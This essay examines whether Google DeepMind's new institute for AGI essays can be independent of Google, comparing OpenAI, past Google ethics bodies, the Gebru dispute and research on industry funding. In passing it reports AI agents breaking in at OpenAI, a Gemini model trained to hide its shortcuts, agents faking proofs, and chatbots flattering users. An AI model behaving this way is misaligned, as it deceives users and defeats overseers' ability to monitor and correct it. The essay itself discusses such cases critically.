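OpenAI can say that it has made sacrifices for safety. It writes that its new controls brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", and in August it was holding back its largest planned reinforcement learning run. It let outside researchers investigate its worst failure and publish what they found. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asks governments to test models before release and to help slow frontier development when safety falls behind.

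However, most of this followed a break-in by OpenAI's own agents. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company was also short of computing power in September, when it stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan. Pausing some training may therefore have been less of a sacrifice than it looked, because it could free chips for customers.

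The strongest argument for Google DeepMind is that it prepares before a disaster forces it to. It had safety case reviews a year before OpenAI published its guidelines, its researchers published a way to measure hidden reasoning before the row over Astra, and Hassabis proposed his testing body before the Hugging Face break-in became public. It has also held off announcing AGI, although doing so would have pleased investors. The argument's weakness is that much of this consists of proposals and measurements, which are a far smaller sacrifice for a company than stopping a training run.

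## Whether a company's institute can be independent

Google DeepMind publishes some of its proposals and measurements on a site that Google owns. Independence matters most when readers have to take the author's word for something, such as an account of what happened during a Gemini training run, which hardly anyone outside Google can check. It matters less for an argument about tax policy, which anyone can check, whoever employs its author.

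### What insiders can offer

A researcher at a leading lab sees frontier models months before the public does. Academics can pay to use a finished model, but they can't usually watch a company train one. Only Google could have reported that a misplaced penalty taught one of its models to stop mentioning its shortcuts.

Insiders can also act on what they find, while a professor outside the company has to rely on someone there reading the paper. Gabriel, the lab's philosopher, argues that a chatbot that seeks its users' approval will end up flattering them, because flattery is the most efficient way to get it. According to 虎嗅网, this work has influenced how Google trains Gemini.

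The disclaimer probably also helps, because without it Shah and Dragan might have needed agreement from lawyers and product managers to suggest a legal limit on how companies design models. The directors have also published at least one outsider, Cave, and told readers to expect disagreement.

An author with a conflict of interest can still be right. A critic who dismisses Shah and Dragan because Google pays them still has to explain what is wrong with limiting opaque serial depth.

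### How a publisher can steer a debate

Google pledged to spend up to S$262.5 billion (about US$205 billion) on AI in 2026 and has concentrated its AI leadership in California to compete with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* (2026). All three of the institute's directors are Google executives. The French article *Google DeepMind lance Institut DeepMind* describes the institute as a think tank inside the company and a new platform for Hassabis's campaign to prepare society for AGI.

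The directors could influence the debate without editing anyone's essay, because they can choose the subjects and the authors. The site's menu listed eleven pieces on 29 October, and Genewein's essay brought the total to twelve in November. None of the twelve titles is about Google's market power, the copyright in its training data, the electricity its data centres use, or its agreement with the US military, though some of the essays may mention these subjects.

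The wording of a question matters too. If an editor asks ten economists how society should share the gains from AGI, all ten can answer sincerely and disagree with one another, but the collection will still have no place for someone who expects few gains or thinks Google should stop developing AGI.

Authors can also censor themselves. Google pays many of its staff partly in shares, so an employee with two good ideas for an essay may decide it is wiser to write about retraining workers than about breaking up Google, and no editor would see the second idea. An academic who hopes for early access to a model next year could make the same choice.

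DeepMind's founders once suggested giving the company the legal structure of a nonprofit, arguing that powerful AI "shouldn't be controlled by a single corporate entity". Google replied that this made no sense given how much money it had put in, according to press reports quoted in the forum post *DeepMind and Google Brain are merging*. Two of those founders, Hassabis and Legg, now direct the institute. Control of the technology is a much bigger matter than editorial control of essays, but Google's reason for refusing would apply to anything it pays for.

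### Google's earlier ethics bodies and publication disputes

In October 2017 DeepMind announced a research group called DeepMind Ethics & Society. It had eight full-time staff, planned to have about 25 within a year, and would work with six unpaid outside fellows, according to *Deepmind ai ethics society research group* (2017), a copy of a report by The Verge. The fellows included Bostrom and James Manyika, who was then at the consultancy McKinsey and is now one of the institute's directors.

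DeepMind said the group would help technologists put ethics into practice and help society anticipate the effects of AI. It also promised to attach no conditions to its research grants and to disclose when outside co-authors had received its money. The institute's home page has no such promises. DeepMind no longer runs a group under that name. Gabriel and others at the lab still work on many of its subjects, so its disappearance is weak evidence that Google wanted to silence anyone. But the group's promises were useful to the public only while it existed.

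Google's Advanced Technology External Advisory Council lasted nine days. Google named its eight outside members on 26 March 2019 and planned four meetings for that year. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against one member, Kay Coles James, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. On 4 April Google dissolved the council, saying that it could not work as intended "in the current environment" and that Google would find other ways to get outside opinions. The trouble was that Google had picked the members and its own employees did not trust the choice. The council never had a chance to disagree with Google, so its collapse has little bearing on censorship.

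The most serious dispute was over a paper that Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's Ethical AI team, wrote with several co-authors in late 2020. It described the dangers of large language models, including their energy use and the biases they learn from text. Google told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove its employees' names. She asked who had objected and why, and said that if Google didn't tell her, she would agree a date to leave. Google treated this as an immediate resignation, but Gebru says Google fired her.

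Jeff Dean, then head of Google's AI research, wrote that the authors had allowed one day for an internal review that needed two weeks, and had ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Gebru's colleagues replied that reviewers often cleared papers at short notice. Pichai apologised that the episode had led some employees to doubt their place at the company, and promised to review what had happened. Later that month Reuters reported that Google had added a review for "sensitive topics", and that a manager had told the researchers writing one paper to "take great care to strike a positive tone".

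The Gebru case is good evidence that Google has used its power over its employees' papers, and a disagreement about deadlines is a weak explanation for losing the co-leader of an ethics team. But the paper still came out in March 2021, so Google did not keep the ideas from the public. Google doesn't seem to have banned the subject either. 虎嗅网 notes that in 2021 Gabriel's team at DeepMind warned about some of the same dangers of language models, including bias, misinformation and environmental harm. Someone at Google may have objected to the Gebru paper's tone or timing, or DeepMind may have had more freedom than the rest of Google.

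If DeepMind had any independence from Google, it later lost some of it. According to Huxiu (虎嗅网), the lab's freedom to do pure research fell sharply after ChatGPT's success led Google to tie its future to DeepMind's technology. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. They had to convince more people of a paper's merits, and could face a six-month wait if it covered a strategically valuable part of generative AI. Staff also said the lab had become reluctant to release papers that compared Gemini unfavourably with rival models, and had blocked one about weaknesses in ChatGPT because it might look hostile. The company replied that its new policies preserved its teams' ability to publish. A person close to it said it did not block papers about security flaws.

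Delaying publication to stop rivals from copying a method is normal commercial secrecy, and readers of the institute's essays lose little by it. Withholding a comparison because Gemini does badly is much worse, because it would bias the published evidence in Google's favour. The paper about agents faking proofs shows that the lab does still publish embarrassing results, but it tested only Gemini and so made no comparison with a rival.

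In August 2026, weeks before the institute opened, Google began moving a team of about 90 people who work on AI responsibility out of DeepMind and into its global affairs organisation. DIGITIMES's *Google moves AI safety team into global affairs in DeepMind overhaul* (2026) reports worries inside the company that the team would be closer to lobbying, less independent and less able to spot risks in new models. Blueprint for Free Speech's *Google shakeup sparks fears over AI safety* adds a concern that the team would lose access. The move could have a reasonable motive, since a team that advises the whole company may not belong inside one lab. Whether the fears were justified depends on whether the team still sees models before release and can still delay one.

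These events also raise the question of whether an employee's essay must first pass the company's ordinary publication review. The home page doesn't explain this. If review is required, Google could have approved everything on the site despite disowning it in the disclaimer.

### What research on industry funding found

Medicine has the best evidence on what happens when companies pay for research into their own products. In a 2017 review for Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical studies, Andreas Lundh and colleagues combined 75 papers that compared industry-funded studies of drugs and medical devices with other studies. The industry-funded studies reported favourable results 27 per cent more often and reached favourable conclusions 34 per cent more often. If half of the other studies reached favourable conclusions, about two-thirds of the industry-funded ones would.

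The standard checks for bias did not explain the gap. By those measures, companies' studies were about as well designed as the others, and they were better at concealing from patients and doctors who was getting which treatment. The bias probably came from choices the checks do not cover, such as testing a new drug against a low dose of an old one or not publishing a disappointing trial.

The institute's essays are more like review articles than drug trials, because the writer decides how to weigh other people's evidence. In 1998, Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 reviews of the health effects of passive smoking. Of the 31 whose authors had links to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that passive smoking was not harmful, compared with 10 of the other 75. The quality of the reviews did not account for the difference.

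Neither study shows that money changed anyone's mind, because the researchers couldn't assign funding at random. Tobacco companies looked for scientists who already doubted the dangers of smoking. Google doesn't need to change anyone's mind either, since people who think nobody should build AGI rarely apply to a lab that is trying to build it. Readers get a slanted selection of views whether Google influences what its authors write or hires people who already share its views, but the remedies differ. Protecting authors from pressure would help with the first problem, while the second requires different authors.

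The comparison between tobacco and AGI is also limited. By 1998 there was strong evidence that passive smoking was harmful, so a reader could tell which reviews were wrong. Nobody can yet check an essay about the economy after AGI in the same way, so any bias is harder to detect or prove.

### Who appoints the head, who pays and who can veto

Other bodies that study technologies or their dangers have handled these conflicts in different ways.

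| Body | Who chooses its leaders | Who pays | Who could stop a publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind Institute | Not stated; all three directors are Google executives | Presumably Google | Presumably Legg as managing editor, and Google as owner of the site |
| Anthropic Institute | Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic, which hosts the work |
| Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence | University of Cambridge | A charity's founding grant, and other grants | Normally nobody but the author |
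| Health Effects Institute | An independent board | The US government and the motor industry, about equally | Neither sponsor |

The Anthropic Institute is the closest parallel. Anthropic put one of its founders, Jack Clark, in charge. In Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei, the company's chief executive, links to the institute's work to support his claim that AI now writes most of the code at major AI companies, and then argues for new laws. The claim may well be true, but he is making a case to governments with evidence from a body he ultimately controls. Hassabis could do the same with an essay from the DeepMind Institute.

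The Leverhulme Centre, where Cave works, began with a £10 million grant from the Leverhulme Trust, to be spent over up to ten years. Its academics don't need the trust's permission to publish. But universities take company money too. A 2021 study by Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla found that more than half of the AI researchers at four leading universities whose funding could be traced had received some from large technology companies. The Leverhulme Centre was itself a planned partner of DeepMind Ethics & Society in 2017. Such a connection is normal in a small field and no reason to think Cave softened his essay, but it shows how hard it is to find a complete outsider.

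The Health Effects Institute in Boston is the most encouraging example of company funding. The US Environmental Protection Agency and makers of cars and engines have shared its costs since 1980. In the 1990s, industry groups attacked a Harvard study that linked fine particles in the air of six American cities to earlier deaths, and demanded that others check the data. The institute commissioned a separate team to reanalyse the data, and in 2000 the team confirmed the main finding. This went against the interests of the carmakers, who had paid for half of the work but could not choose the researchers or block the report. The other half of the money came from the agency, which had very different interests. Google could copy this by funding a board that it does not appoint, ideally alongside a government or a charity.

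### Counting authors and costly recommendations

The site's menu lists titles without authors, so this count covers only eight of the twelve pieces and leaves out those on work, science, agent swarms and global benefit. The eight have twelve authors in total. Nine are Google employees, Bratton is a visiting researcher at Google, and Cave is an outsider. The last, Andrew Koh, worked with Imas on what Imas calls the first project "from our group", which suggests a close connection to Google DeepMind but doesn't show who employs Koh. Google therefore employs between 75 and 92 per cent of the authors, depending on whether Bratton and Koh count as employees. Only Cave's essay has no Google employee among its authors, and four of the other seven have at least one director as an author.

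The authors' recommendations are more informative than their employer. A Google employee's support for a proposal is stronger evidence that the proposal is good if it would hurt Google. Suppose, purely for illustration, that employees endorse 90 per cent of good proposals that would help Google and 60 per cent of bad ones. An endorsement then raises the probability that such a proposal is good from 50 to 60 per cent. If they endorse 40 per cent of good proposals that would hurt Google and only 5 per cent of bad ones, an endorsement raises the probability from 50 to 89 per cent.

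Three of the eight essays discuss measures that could cost Google a significant amount.

| Essay | Possible cost to Google | Why the cost may be smaller than it looks |
|---|---|---|
| Hassabis on testing | Fees, blocked releases and perhaps a slowdown | Rivals would face the same rules, and the labs would help write the first tests |
| Shah and Dragan on readable reasoning | Limits on designs such as DiffusionGemma | OpenAI's Astra might face the limits first |
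| Jacobs and Imas on economic policy | Higher taxes, if companies have to fund the support | Other taxpayers could fund much of it |

The first two are clear cases, even after allowing for the last column. A company that only wanted to protect its profits would have little reason to publish a method that flags one of its own models. The main proposals in the other five essays would place little burden on Google. Debating AGI widely, choosing good goals for society and measuring how well agents coordinate need not delay Gemini's release.

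*Cheaters and whistleblowers in the agent swarm* is also awkward for Google, although it isn't included in the count of authors. But Constantin had reported the experiment on 8 September, eight days before the institute opened. By then, Hassabis's plan had been public for two months, and Shah's method for measuring reasoning for six months. The institute has usefully given these ideas a wider audience, but its editors took little risk, because Google had already allowed the material to be made public.

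Two clear cases out of eight is a quarter, but the eight are not a random sample of what the institute will publish, since new publications often begin with the founders' colleagues. Even if they were, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 65 per cent. The proportion of outsiders after a year or two will be a fairer test.

Readers also never see what the editors reject, and publishing more essays would not solve that problem. Suppose the editors receive twenty essays, ten of them critical of Google, and they reject eight of the critical ones and accept the rest. The public sees twelve essays, two of them critical. The site would look the same if the editors had received only those twelve and accepted them all.

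### Disclosures that would settle more

Readers could tell these two explanations apart if the institute published how many essays it receives and accepts each year, with separate figures for Google employees and outsiders. It would also need to report how many essays its editors commission, because editors who invite every author never have to reject an essay. The institute could also let authors publish rejected essays elsewhere and explain what happened. Outsiders could do this without any concession from Google, but employees would need a written promise that the company's own review would not stop them.

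It would also help readers if each essay disclosed the author's pay from Google, any shares in the company, and whether its lawyers or press office asked for changes. Medical journals have long required authors to declare their financial interests. Disclosure wouldn't remove bias, but readers who learned that the press office had requested no changes could stop worrying about that kind of interference.

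The directors could test their promise of disagreement now. They could ask Gebru to write about how companies review research, or ask Chughtai, who left the lab and warned that time was running out, to argue that Google should stop developing AGI. If either refused, that would prove nothing about the institute. If one accepted, the directors could publish the essay unaltered and write a signed reply.
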